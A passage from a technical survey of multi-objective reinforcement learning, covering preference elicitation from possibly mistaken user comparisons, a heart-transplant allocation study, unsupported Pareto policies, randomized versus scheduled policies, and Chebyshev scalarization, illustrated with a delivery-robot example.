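Checking every combination takes too long when there are many policies, so Zhang and colleagues add one policy at a time. They use a mixed-integer program to find the policy that raises the expected value most at each step. For two options, this guarantees at least 75% of the best achievable value. In the delivery robot example, the method picks B and then D, for an expected value of 7.46, or 90% of the best. If a choice among policies is too complex to put to a person, the robot looks for an easier question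 about short sequences of events, choosing the one whose answer best predicts which policy the user would have chosen.

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites work on unknown weights in which users compare outcome vectors, and other work in which they compare policies or sets of trajectories.

### Wrong answers

All the guarantees so far assume that the user never makes a mistake. Suppose a user with w = 0.6 accidentally chooses D over B. The planner then restricts w to at most 5/13, computes a regret of zero, and sends the robot along route D. That route is worth 4 to the user, while A is worth 7.2. Several wrong answers can also contradict each other and leave no feasible weights.

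Weng, Busa-Fekete and Hüllermeier, in *Interactive Q-Learning with Ordinal Rewards and Unreliable Tutor*, replace the hard cuts with a Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring V to V′ is

1 / (1 + exp(−c w · (V − V′)))

The number c measures the user's reliability. At c = 0 the answers are random, and as c grows they approach perfect accuracy. With c = 1, the user in the example would wrongly prefer D to B about 6% of the time, and B to A about 40% of the time. The second mistake is more common but lowers the value by only 0.4.

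Their learner is not given the transition probabilities and keeps a vector of reward counts for each action. It estimates the reward values that best fit the user's answers so far, then repeats the estimate on random resamples of those answers to see how much the values vary. When comparing two vectors, it asks the user only if the estimates do not clearly favour one.

In random MDPs with 100 to 500 states, the learner asked the user about roughly 8% to 20% of comparisons. Its average loss was below 1% relative to a learner that used the true rewards. But each run had 100,000 steps with at least one comparison per step, so even 8% means at least 8,000 questions. The results show that a planner can learn from unreliable answers, but the method needs more answers than a person could give.

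*Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) combines the current-solution rule with answers that may be wrong. The planner keeps a probability density over the weights and updates it after each answer. A mistaken answer can make the true weights less likely but doesn't exclude them, so later answers can correct the mistake. The planner chooses questions and recommendations by expected regret instead of worst-case regret, so the stopping rule no longer limits every user's loss. A user with unusual weights may lose much more than the average.

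## Learning weights from comparisons, with guarantees and with people

Most of the rules in the previous section choose questions to settle one decision, and the planner often cannot tell beforehand how many questions it will need. It can instead estimate the weights from a limited number of comparisons, then solve an ordinary MDP with the estimated weights.

### Comparing policies

*Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) assumes a known MDP with k objectives and a fixed number of steps. The user compares two policies and names the better one if their values differ by more than ε, or calls them indistinguishable otherwise. The planner cannot choose ε because it measures the user's precision.

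1. For each objective, find the policy that maximizes it. The user compares these k policies, and the winner becomes the benchmark π₁.
2. Add policies π₂, π₃ and so on, keeping the value vectors linearly independent. Each time, look in directions perpendicular to the value vectors found so far, and take the policy that reaches furthest in one of them. Stop when every policy's value vector is a combination of those found.
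3. For each added policy πᵢ, estimate αᵢ, its value to the user divided by the benchmark's value.
4. Solve the equations w · V₁ = 1 and w · (αᵢV₁ − Vᵢ) = 0, and find the optimal policy for the resulting weights.

The difficulty is in step 3, because a comparison reveals which policy is better but not by how much. Shao and colleagues therefore assume a "do nothing" policy that earns zero on every objective. Following π₁ with probability α and doing nothing otherwise is worth α times as much as π₁, so the planner can adjust α until the user finds this mixture indistinguishable from πᵢ. (If πᵢ is better than the benchmark, the planner dilutes πᵢ instead.)

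For the delivery robot, staying at home is route D, which has some value because it saves the battery, so the option worth zero would have to be a failed trip that delivers nothing and drains the battery. Suppose the user has w = 0.6 and ε = 0.1. Route A is worth 7.2 and D is worth 4, so A becomes the benchmark. The planner then asks the user to compare D with a gamble between A and a failed trip.

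| Probability of A | Value of the gamble | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3.6 | D is better |
| 3/4 | 5.4 | The gamble is better |
| 5/8 | 4.5 | The gamble is better |
| 9/16 | 4.05 | Indistinguishable |

With α = 9/16, the equations give a weight on parcels of 0.597 after rescaling. This took five questions, whereas finding the best route by comparing routes directly takes at most two. The extra questions give the planner a rough estimate of w.

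The error in each ratio is roughly proportional to ε divided by the benchmark's value to the user, so that value must not be close to zero. Step 1 ensures this. The optimal policy's value is a sum of k terms, one per objective, and no term can exceed the value of the policy that maximizes that objective. The best of these k policies therefore has at least 1/k of the optimal value, or 1/(2k) after allowing for the user's imprecision.

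The procedure takes O(k log(k/ε)) comparisons. The resulting policy's loss is at most of order (√k + 1)^(d + 14/3) ε^(1/3), where d ≤ k is the number of policies in the basis. A variant replaces the exponential factor with k^(13/6) by ignoring policies that add little in any new direction. Setting the cutoff for ignoring a policy requires an estimate of ε, which the planner can get by asking the user to compare the benchmark with slightly diluted versions of it.

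The cube root makes both guarantees weak, since a user who is a thousand times more precise gets a bound only ten times smaller. Shao and colleagues leave open whether a better dependence on ε is possible.

### Showing a policy as a few trajectories

People cannot easily judge a policy written as a long list of states and actions. Comparing single trajectories (courses of events) is easier but can be uninformative. Suppose one policy leads to either a good trip or a bad one, and another always leads to a mediocre trip. The user prefers the good trip to the mediocre one and the mediocre trip to the bad one, whatever the odds of a good trip under the first policy, so we cannot tell from these comparisons which policy the user prefers.

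Shao and colleagues instead show each policy as a small set of trajectories with probabilities, chosen so that the average return equals the policy's value vector. In their example, driving to the airport has a 90% chance of taking 40 minutes and a 10% chance of taking three hours, while the subway always takes an hour. Driving averages 54 minutes, so it is better for someone who cares only about expected time.

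By Carathéodory's theorem, k + 1 trajectories are enough. If an average uses more than k + 1 points in k dimensions, one can shift the probabilities without changing the average until one probability reaches zero, then drop that point. The number of trajectories can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so the algorithm avoids listing them all. It keeps k + 1 partial trajectories, extends each by every possible next state, and compresses the result back to k + 1 before the next step. Its running time is polynomial, of order k⁴H|S| + kH|S|² for H steps.

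Drawing trajectories at random would be simpler but could miss rare events. A crash that happens once in 10,000 trips will probably not appear among 100 sampled trips. If an objective counts crashes, the set must include at least one trajectory with a crash to match the average exactly. But the set preserves only averages, so it can misrepresent how much outcomes vary. This doesn't matter for a user with linear preferences, but it could mislead anyone who dislikes risk.

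### Asking about outcomes instead of patients

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* collects outcome comparisons from real people. Earlier surveys on organ allocation asked which of two patients should come first, or which patient attribute should matter more. The United States used the second kind of question to design its current lung allocation rules and is considering a similar system for hearts.

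The researchers object that such questions confuse means with ends. People may want fewer deaths on the waiting list without knowing which priority rule would achieve that. Participants in their study therefore compare outcomes for the whole system, such as survival on the waiting list and the distance hearts travel, and an optimization algorithm finds the rule. The researchers assume linear utilities, partly because learning arbitrary ones can require exponentially many questions.

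The profiles in the questions are hypothetical and may not be achievable by any feasible policy. The researchers scale each objective from 0 to 1 and use profiles of length one. If the weight vector also has length one, it is the user's favourite profile, so finding the favourite also finds the weights.

The algorithm asks questions in two phases, and the first uses cutting planes. It finds the analytic centre of the weight set, a point well away from all the boundaries. It then asks about two profiles that are equally good at the centre and differ in the direction where the weights are most uncertain. Either answer cuts the set through its centre. This works quickly at first, but it can stall when high accuracy is needed, and it sets no limit in advance on the number of questions.

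The second phase, sieving, does have one. It starts from a fine grid of candidate profiles and removes those the first phase ruled out. In each round, the user sorts a random sample of the rest by comparing pairs. When the user ranks x above y and y above z, a profile p cannot beat x if x − p is a sum of nonnegative multiples of x − y and y − z. Inferences like this remove at least half the candidates per round on average, without further questions.

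### How many questions are necessary

Any method needs at least about (d − 1) log₃(1/ε) questions to guarantee an estimate within ε of the true weight vector for d objectives. Each question asks for a comparison with three possible answers, including a tie, so Q questions can have at most 3^Q different sets of answers. Covering all weight vectors to within ε takes at least about (1/ε)^(d−1) different estimates, and each needs its own set of answers. For six objectives and ε = 0.05, the minimum is 14 questions, ignoring constants.

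The two-phase method needs an expected number of questions at most of order d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε)), plus a fixed number for the first phase. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) presents a method that needs O(d log(d/ε)) questions, which is much closer to the minimum.

In simulations with six objectives, the two-phase method needed only slightly more questions than Ge and colleagues' method, and fewer than either phase alone or a method based on minimax regret. Cutting planes alone took up to around 50 questions, and sieving alone took more than 100 at high accuracy. Random questioning did not reach the target within 250 questions.

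When the simulated users made errors, the two-phase method's estimates got worse, but they still had 30% less error than those of Ge and colleagues' method. With errors of up to 0.1 in each comparison, the researchers report that the estimates were within 0.35 of the true weights, although the target was 0.05.

Sieving is vulnerable to errors in the answers because an inference that uses large multiples of several answers also multiplies their errors. The researchers therefore limit the sum of the multiples to B, which was 4 in the study. If each answer is off by at most δ, a removed profile can be better than the one that ruled it out, but only by at most Bδ plus a small tolerance. With this limit, the algorithm may remove fewer profiles per round, so the bound on the number of questions is no longer guaranteed to hold.

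### The user study

Twenty-six people from academic communities, 14 of them with doctorates, completed the study. The researchers excluded another 22 who gave up after an average of 8.3 questions. Those who finished answered an average of 39.8 questions, ranging from 17 to 74, and then ten random questions to test the result. Participants could answer that two options were too close to call.

| Objective | Scale, worst to best | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
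|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor heart | 5 to 22 years | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 50% to 100% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Transplant rate within one year | 40% to 100% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate, biologically disadvantaged patients | 20% to 80% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplant rate, socioeconomically disadvantaged patients | 20% to 80% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Distance travelled per heart | 1,000 to 0 miles | 0.04 | 0.04 |

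"Biologically disadvantaged" patients are those who are hard to match with a donor, for example because they have blood type O. The weights apply to the whole scale, like the scaling factors in additive reward models. On average, participants valued one more life year per heart as much as 3.9 percentage points of survival on the waiting list.

The researchers combined the participants' weights by averaging them. The best policy for the average weights maximizes average utility, and if each person's estimated weights are within ε of the true ones, the average estimate is within ε of the true average. But the average depends on how one normalizes the weights. Suppose one person has weights (1, 0) and another has (0.5, 0.5). Their average is (0.75, 0.25). Rescaling both vectors to length one gives the second person more influence, and the average then has proportions of about 0.71 to 0.29. An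 average can also hide disagreement. The weights for biologically disadvantaged patients have a standard deviation larger than their mean.

Participants' estimated weights correctly predicted 75.8% of their answers to the ten test questions, or 80.0% excluding answers that were too close to call. Nearly two thirds of the errors were on fairly close comparisons, where the predicted difference in utility was at most 0.1. Counting these errors as correct raises the first figure to 91.2%.

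To look for preferences that weights cannot capture, the researchers used three language models to predict the same answers. The models were given each participant's earlier answers and written explanations. Only 13 people had written explanations, and for them the linear weights predicted 82.3% of answers correctly. The language models reached at most 73.1% on their own and 79.2% when they were also given the linear weights. Using the linear prediction for clear cases and a language model for close ones gave at most 77.7%.

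This is modest evidence for linear preferences. The 13 people answered ten test questions each, so the gap between 82.3% and 79.2% is four answers out of 130. The language models may also have missed real patterns. And the linear model's errors could come from nonlinear preferences or from inconsistent answers. Asking some questions twice would help separate the two explanations.

### The resulting allocation policy

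The researchers then trained an allocation policy for the average weights on data from January to March 2019 and simulated it on the rest of that year. They compared it with current US policy, with a greedy policy that gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most life years, and with the best allocation in hindsight.

| | Current policy | Greedy | New policy | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
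| Life years gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Survival on the waiting list | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant rate within one year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, biologically disadvantaged | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Transplant rate, socioeconomically disadvantaged | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
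| Elicited utility | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Competitive ratio | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1 |

The competitive ratio is a policy's utility divided by the hindsight optimum. The new policy is better than the current policy on every objective except distance, so its advantage depends little on the exact weights.

The ratios are less informative than they seem because they depend on where each scale starts. The survival scale starts at 50%. If it started at 0%, with the same value per percentage point, every policy would gain 0.28, and the current policy's ratio would rise from 0.66 to 0.79 without any change in preferences. Regret, the loss compared with the hindsight optimum, doesn't depend on where the scales start. It is 0.158 for the current policy, 0.036 for the greedy policy and 0.025 for the new policy. The new policy therefore removes 84% of the current policy's regret, but the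 greedy policy removes 77% without needing a survey.

The new policy was also trained to maximize this utility function, while the current policy was not designed for it. The figures show that the optimization worked, but not that patients, surgeons or the public would choose the new policy. Even the participants might not prefer it to the greedy policy, because its lead of 0.011 is well within the range where the linear model made most of its errors. Asking participants to compare the two policies' actual outcomes would be a more direct test.

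### Accurate weights and good decisions

A regret guarantee for one set of policies may not hold for another, and in heart allocation the feasible outcomes change with the patients, the supply of donors and medical practice. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* therefore aims for accurate weights. Suppose the estimate û is within ε of the true weights u. Let x̂ be the best feasible outcome for û, and x\* the best for u. Since û · (x\* − x̂) ≤ 0, the loss is

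u · (x\* − x̂) ≤ (u − û) · (x\* − x̂) ≤ ε‖x\* − x̂‖

This holds for any feasible set, including one that nobody had thought of when the user answered the questions.

For a fixed set of policies, accurate weights can be unnecessary. Shao and colleagues give an example with basis policies whose value vectors are (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, η), where η is tiny. If η = 0.01, an error of 0.01 in the third policy's ratio changes the estimated third weight by 1. But no policy gets more than 0.01 of the third objective, so this changes any policy's estimated value by at most 0.01. Their proof therefore bounds the error in policy values directly, because a bound based on the error in the weights would be useless here.

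Experiments in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) show the same difference. They compare questions chosen to be informative about the weights with questions chosen by regret. After ten questions in a driving task, the informative questions led to more accurate weights, but both methods produced equally good driving. The regret-based method improved the driving faster between the second and eighth questions.

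The planner also needs to choose its own questions to learn accurate weights. Ge and colleagues prove that a learner given comparisons chosen by someone else can efficiently learn to predict answers to further questions of the same kind. But for many distributions of questions, it cannot recover the weights, even if every answer is correct. If the robot's user compared only B with D, the planner could predict every answer correctly but determine only which side of 5/13 the weight is on. When the learner chooses the questions, it can efficiently recover the weights too.

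*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) measures both kinds of error. It treats errors in the weights as a problem if someone interprets the weights as the importance of each consideration, as in the heart study's published table of what participants value.

### When the objectives are also unknown

If the planner does not know how much of each objective an action earns, it can learn at most the combined reward Φw from comparisons by one user with fixed weights. For any invertible matrix S, the objectives ΦS with weights S⁻¹w give the same combined reward and therefore the same answers, so the planner cannot separate the objectives from the weights without more information.

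Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the teacher a set of weights with each comparison. A teacher might judge which of two short stretches of driving is better if safety counts for 70% and speed for 30%. The learner then fits a reward vector whose weighted sums explain the answers. This is the reverse of the usual problem, since the weights are known and the objectives are not. Comparisons under enough different weights can determine every objective, up to constants that do not affect the comparisons. The method performed about as well as a learner with the true rewards on benchmark tasks, and better on an energy-management task and a highway-driving task. But the teacher must be able to judge behaviour under weights that are not their own.

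*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) learns from several teachers, each with their own trade-off between the underlying objectives. It fits a separate reward model to each teacher and treats the teachers' utilities as the objectives, so the weights now set how much each teacher counts. It can find compromises between teachers without identifying the underlying objectives. However, it can only find policies for mixtures of the teachers' trade-offs. For example, if there are two teachers, and one puts 70% of the weight on speed and the other 40%, no mixture puts 90% on it.

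Simulated teachers answered 3,900 questions each in the standard setup, though 260 were enough for adequate policies on a running task. Adikari and colleagues also acted as teachers themselves, answering 200 questions per teacher in under half an hour. One teacher wanted speed and the other wanted calm movement, and the method learned policies that balanced the two. This shows that learning from human answers is feasible, but it does not show how well the method would work with people unfamiliar with it.

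*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* lets an expert give more informative answers when comparing two trajectories. The expert can say that the first is better than the second, worse, equal, or incomparable, meaning that the objectives conflict. In the paper's model, the probability of each answer depends only on the sum of the differences in the objectives and on how much those differences vary. The learner knows the number of objectives and a list of features from which they are built.

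Even with unlimited data, the learner can identify only part of the expert's utility.

- It can always identify the sum of the objectives.
- With two objectives, it can identify each one except for which is which and how strongly they conflict. Differences of (8, −5) and (−5, 8) have the same sum and the same spread.
- With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit equally well. For example, differences of (3, 0, 0) and (−1, 2, 2) have the same sum and spread, although the first is a clear improvement and the second involves a trade-off.

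The best policy for equal weights is therefore always correct. With two objectives, the policies the learner finds for other weights are also optimal for some true weights, but those true weights may cover too narrow a range. If the learner understates the conflict by a factor c, a weight of w on the learned objectives acts like a true weight of ½ + c(w − ½). With c = 0.2, the true weights range only from 0.4 to 0.6, so the delivery robot would never discover route D.

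With three objectives, the paper guarantees Pareto optimality for weights within a distance of about 0.41 from equal weights. If two objectives have equal weights, the third can have up to two thirds of the total. Beyond that distance, the guarantee is only approximate, because a positive weight on a learned objective can amount to a negative weight on a real one. In the example above, the first learned objective could be two thirds of the sum of the second and third real objectives, minus one third of the first. A user who put all the weight on it would be asking for less of the first real objective.

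## Trade-offs on the Pareto front that weights cannot select

Route C, with 3 parcels and 7 units of battery, is on the Pareto front of the four routes, but no weight makes it the best. Such a policy is called unsupported. It can still suit a user whose trade-off is not a weighted sum. A courier that has promised to deliver three parcels and otherwise wants to save battery would choose C, because D delivers fewer and A and B use more battery.

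Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine owner who can dig at a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. The third site might not have the highest weighted sum under any weights, but the owner may prefer it because it at least partly satisfies clients who want different minerals.

### Why no weight selects route C

If we plot the routes with parcels on the horizontal axis and battery on the vertical axis, the points of equal worth for a fixed w form a straight line. Raising the worth slides this line outwards, and the last route it touches is the best one. The segment from D at (0, 10) to B at (8, 5) passes through (3, 8.125), directly above C, so the sliding line always reaches C before it reaches at least one of B and D.

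If the robot can randomize, it can average (3, 8.125) by taking B with probability 3/8 and D with probability 5/8. This gives as many parcels as C and 1.125 more units of battery. Any probability of B between 3/8 and 3/5 gives at least as much of both as C. So C is redundant if the robot may randomize and the user cares only about averages.

A planner that learns weights from comparisons will infer the wrong preferences for a user who wants C. No weight makes C better than both B and D, so the planner might wrongly treat one of the user's answers as a mistake.

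### When randomizing is unacceptable

The mixture of B and D is better than C only on average. On any single trip, the robot has a 5/8 chance of delivering nothing, so the courier would break its promise more often than not. A user whose preferences are a weighted sum would accept this gamble but would not need it, because B or D alone is always at least as good as the mixture. Only users with nonlinear preferences have a use for the mixture, and many of them will also care about what happens on each trip.

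Randomizing can also be unfair. An example that Roijers and colleagues adapt from White has one state and three actions, with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Suppose the two objectives are benefits to two people and γ = 0.9. Always taking the third action gives each person 10. Tossing a coin once and then always favouring the winner gives each an expected 15, but one person gets 30 and the other gets nothing. Tossing the coin at every step also gives each an expected 15, but with a standard deviation of only 3.4. The two coin-tossing policies have the same value vector, so a planner that compares only value vectors cannot distinguish them.

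Roijers and colleagues think it may be inappropriate to choose a patient's treatment by flipping a coin. Grand-Clément's worry about leaving part of the decision to a random number generator also applies here. A good average outcome over many patients does not help those who got the worse treatment.

If the decision is repeated, a fixed schedule can replace the randomness. In White's example, alternating between the first two actions gives (15.8, 14.2), which is better for both people than the third action's (10, 10). Alternating is better whenever γ is above 1/2. When γ is at least 1/2, every random mixture of the two actions has the same value vector as some fixed schedule. The delivery robot could likewise take B on three of every eight trips and D on the other five. To follow a schedule, the agent has to keep track of time, and the courier's customers still get nothing on some days.

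### Which policies the planner needs

Roijers and colleagues classify solutions by the user's scalarization function, the policies allowed, and whether the planner knows the weights. A scalarization function is "increasing" if the user never prefers less of an objective.

| Scalarization | Allowed policies | Weights known | Weights unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Deterministic or stochastic | One deterministic stationary policy | CCS of deterministic stationary policies |
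| Increasing, possibly nonlinear | Deterministic only | One deterministic policy, possibly non-stationary | Pareto coverage set, including non-stationary policies |
| Increasing, possibly nonlinear | Stochastic too | One mixture of deterministic stationary policies | CCS of deterministic stationary policies, which the planner can mix |

This classification applies to users who judge a policy by its average totals. For them, unsupported policies matter only in the middle row.

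That row is also the hardest to compute. In White's example with γ = 0.9, schedules of the first two actions can reach every point on the line from (30, 0) to (0, 30). None of these points dominates another, so the Pareto coverage set is infinite even with one state. Roijers and colleagues mention approximate fronts, which contain a policy within ε of every possible policy on each objective. The planner also cannot store a schedule as one best action per state, because the action depends on the time step.

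### Do linear weights reach every Pareto point?

If stochastic policies are allowed, the achievable value vectors form a convex polytope, because a policy's value vector is linear in its occupancy frequencies, and the set of achievable occupancy frequencies is a polytope.

In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) prove that the value vectors of stationary policies form a convex set and that every Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for some nonnegative weights. They write that researchers had thought for more than a decade that this set was irregularly shaped, and that weighted sums therefore missed part of the Pareto front. They acknowledge that convexity also follows from older results on occupancy frequencies.

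The claim is correct for stochastic policies. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves a sharper version for problems with a fixed number of steps: the policies that are optimal for strictly positive weights are exactly the Pareto-optimal ones. If some weights can be zero, the optimal policies also include weakly Pareto-optimal ones, which no other policy beats on every objective. If only deterministic policies are allowed, weighted sums can miss Pareto-optimal policies, as the robot's route C shows.

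The claim also assumes a given starting state or distribution. In an example from Lu and colleagues, the agent is equally likely to be in either of two states at the next step, whatever it does, and γ = 0.5. The first action earns (1, 5) in the first state and (10, 1) in the second, while the second action earns (5, 1) and (5, 2). Choosing actions by a fair coin toss gives the value vector (8.25, 5.25) from the first state. Taking the first action 60% of the time in the first state and always in the second improves this to (8.9, 5.6). But from the second state, the value vector changes from (12.75, 3.75) to (16.3, 3.2), so the second objective gets worse. No stationary policy improves on the coin toss from both states. A designer who compares policies separately from each starting state would therefore keep the coin-toss policy, although no weights on the two objectives make it optimal.

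### Ties

A policy can be optimal for some weights even though a solver given those weights may not return it. At w = 5/13, the robot's routes B and D tie with all their mixtures, so a solver can return any of them, and most solvers return a deterministic policy. At any other weight, either B or D is strictly better than every mixture of the two. The mixture (3, 8.125) is therefore optimal only at w = 5/13, and no weight reliably produces it.

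Lu and colleagues recognize this problem, pointing out that almost all Pareto-optimal policies are stochastic, while almost all weights lead to deterministic ones. To get a stochastic policy, a learner would have to find exactly the right weights, and even then it would get an arbitrary policy from the same face of the polytope. Their theorem thus shows that the weights exist but does not give users a way to choose a trade-off.

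Max-min learning needs more than the right weights. Park and colleagues show that in White's example, equal weights give the correct max-min value (15 when γ = 0.9), but the solver returns one of the first two actions instead of an equal mixture of the two, so one objective receives no reward.

If the planner has a CCS and its value vectors, it can avoid the problem by choosing the mixture directly. For the robot to deliver 3 parcels on average, the planner solves 8p = 3, where p is the probability of B. The problem mainly affects learners that produce one policy per weight vector and have no separate mixing step.

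Luo and Pappas prove that with K objectives and a strictly increasing scalarization, some optimal policy is a mixture of at most K deterministic Pareto-optimal policies. An optimal value vector must lie on the Pareto front, and therefore on a face of the polytope with at most K − 1 dimensions. By Carathéodory's theorem, it is a mixture of at most K corners of that face. They prove this for long-run average costs, but the argument relies only on the polytope, so it also works for discounted totals. The planner still has to find which corners to mix. With 100 corners and three objectives, there are 161,700 possible triples, although many do not share a face. If the scalarization function is concave, the planner can avoid this search by maximizing it directly over the occupancy frequencies, which is a convex problem.

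### Breaking ties with a bonus for randomness

Lu and colleagues break ties by adding a strongly concave function of the action probabilities to every objective's reward. They use entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. This added term replaces the flat faces of the front with a curved surface, so each weight vector has a single best value vector, which changes continuously with the weights.

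In White's example, the best policy with an entropy bonus of strength α chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(weighted reward/α). The first action is then exp((6w − 3)/α) times as likely as the second. The table shows the weight w that makes this ratio 3:1, and the average reward per step for each objective at w = 1/2, where 1.5 is the best possible.

| Bonus strength α | Weight for a 3:1 ratio | Average reward at w = 1/2 |
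|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.683 | 1.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.518 | 1.498 |
| 0.01 | 0.502 | 1.500 |

A strong bonus makes mixtures easy to select, but the policy takes the third action too often (23% of the time at α = 1 and w = 1/2). If the bonus is weak enough that the policy almost never takes that action, selecting a mixture requires very precise weights.

Lu and colleagues built a learning algorithm, CAPQL, on this idea and tested it on four simulated robots with five random seeds each. It had consistently higher average returns and more stable training than earlier methods based on weighted sums. On the hopper, stronger bonuses made learning faster and steadier, but the strongest one lowered the final return. These results show that the bonus helps training, but not that users can select particular mixtures, because the returns were weighted sums, for which a deterministic policy is already optimal.

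### Chebyshev scalarization

Another way to select policies like C is to use a different scalarization function. Chebyshev scalarization (also spelled Tchebycheff) looks at how far each objective falls short of its best achievable value Vᵢ\*, and minimizes the largest weighted shortfall:

min over V of max over i of λᵢ(Vᵢ\* − Vᵢ)

The robot's best values are 12 parcels and 10 units of battery. Let λ be the weight on the parcel shortfall and 1 − λ the weight on the battery shortfall.

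| Route | Parcel shortfall | Battery shortfall | Best weighted sum when | Best Chebyshev score when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | w ≥ 5/9 | λ ≥ 5/7 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 5/13 ≤ w ≤ 5/9 | 5/14 ≤ λ ≤ 5/7 |
| C | 9 | 3 | never | 1/5 ≤ λ ≤ 5/14 |
| D | 12 | 0 | w ≤ 5/13 | λ ≤ 1/5 |

Every route is now best for some λ. If the robot can randomize, different values of λ also select different mixtures, and λ ≈ 0.17 gives (3, 8.125). Qiu and colleagues prove that some set of Chebyshev weights covers the whole Pareto front, and that for each of these weights all solutions have the same value vector. This is why they prefer Chebyshev scalarization to weighted sums.

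λ is not the worth of a parcel, so the user has to interpret it differently from w. With equal weights, the Chebyshev solution is the minimax-regret policy for completely unknown weights, so it too can change when the robot gains a route that it does not take. A policy can also have the same Chebyshev score as a worse one. For example, a route with 3 parcels and 6.5 units of battery would tie with C at λ = 0.3, because the parcel shortfall determines both scores. The version that Roijers and colleagues describe breaks such ties by adding a small multiple of the sum of the weighted shortfalls to the score.

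Chebyshev scalarization is also harder to optimize, because the planner cannot apply it to each step and add up the results. Roijers and colleagues give an example with rewards of (0, 3) and then (3, 0), and a target of (3, 3). The rewards sum to the target, but with weights of 1/2, each step on its own falls short by 1.5. Ordinary value iteration therefore does not work. As with minimax regret, a linear program over the occupancy frequencies finds the best stochastic policy if the model is known, but finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard. Qiu and colleagues give efficient learning algorithms for stochastic policies but leave the deterministic case open.

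### Linear and Chebyshev weights in experiments

Shah and Jeewa (2025) compared the two scalarizations in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, using small environments with discrete states and actions. They ran Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, separately for each weight setting, in steps of 0.1. They also tested Pareto Q-learning, which learns many trade-offs in one run by keeping sets of value vectors. They averaged all results over ten random seeds.

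In the first environment, a submarine looks for treasure, and the more valuable treasures take longer to reach. The Pareto front of deterministic policies has ten solutions, most of them unsupported.

| Method | Solutions found | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, 11 weight settings | 2 | 777.7 |
| Chebyshev, 11 weight settings | 3 | 779.3 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.8 |
| True front | 10 | 801.8 |

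Linear weights found only the nearest treasure and the most valuable one, as the geometry suggests. Yet these two solutions account for 97% of the full hypervolume, so a high hypervolume does not mean a method has found most of the trade-offs. Randomizing between the two would make some of the missing solutions redundant. For example, one missing solution has a discounted treasure value of 6.78 and a time penalty of 7.46. Going for the most valuable treasure a third of the time and the nearest one otherwise gives about the same treasure value on average, with a time penalty of only about 3.5.

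The learner found only three of the ten solutions with Chebyshev weights, which should be able to select all ten. The eleven weight settings may have been too few. The learner also chose each action by its Chebyshev score, which is unreliable because these scores do not add up over time.

In the second environment, an agent collects three kinds of objects in four connected rooms. Linear weights achieved a hypervolume of 71.4, compared with 49 for Chebyshev weights, and found three more solutions (12 versus 9 in the paper's table, 14 versus 11 in its text). Both methods used 64 weight settings, so many settings led to duplicate solutions or none. Pareto Q-learning could not handle the number of states and actions. The true front is unknown, so linear weights may have done better because the front has few unsupported solutions or because weighted sums are easier to learn with.

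Shah and Jeewa conclude that researchers should learn many policies at once instead of running one learner per weight setting. The treasure results support this, but the four-room results cannot, because the multi-policy alternative did not run there. The study is also too small to show which scalarization is generally better, since it uses only two environments and one basic learning algorithm.

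Jiang and colleagues used a smoother version of Chebyshev scalarization in their city-planning benchmark because it handles non-convex fronts better than weighted sums do. It still had difficulty when the front also had gaps. In one problem, an objective gave no reward until production passed five units, and the learned policies often spent resources on it without reaching that level.

A gap in a learned front does not prove that the missing policies are unsupported. Ambadkar and colleagues kept weighted sums but applied the weights later in each update, and found broader fronts than earlier methods. Because their policies were stochastic, linear weights did not rule out any part of the true front, so at least some of the gaps in earlier results must have come from training.

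## Preferences that no weighted sum expresses

Suppose the delivery robot's user wants at least 6 units of battery left after every trip, as a reserve for emergencies. A trip that leaves this reserve is worth the number of parcels delivered, and any other trip is worth 0. Route C is worth 3. A and B leave too little battery and D delivers no parcels, so each is worth 0. No weighted sum describes this user's preferences, because the user prefers C, which is an unsupported policy.

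### Rewards that no longer add up

With a nonlinear utility, a planner can no longer score each step and add up the scores. In the Chebyshev example from Roijers and colleagues, the agent earns (0, 3) and then (3, 0), which add up to the target of (3, 3). The utility of that total is 0, but the utilities of the two steps add up to −3.03, including a small tie-breaking term.

Value iteration depends on additivity. It chooses an action by comparing future rewards, assuming that past rewards add the same constant to every option. With a nonlinear utility, past rewards can change which option is best.

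### Average outcomes or single runs

With a nonlinear utility, unlike a weighted sum, it matters whether the user applies it to the totals of each run or to the average totals over many runs. Hayes and colleagues call the first criterion "expected scalarised returns" and the second "scalarised expected returns". In their example, a commuter with a flexible employer can make up for late days with early ones, so only the average matters, but if the employer fines every late arrival, each trip matters.

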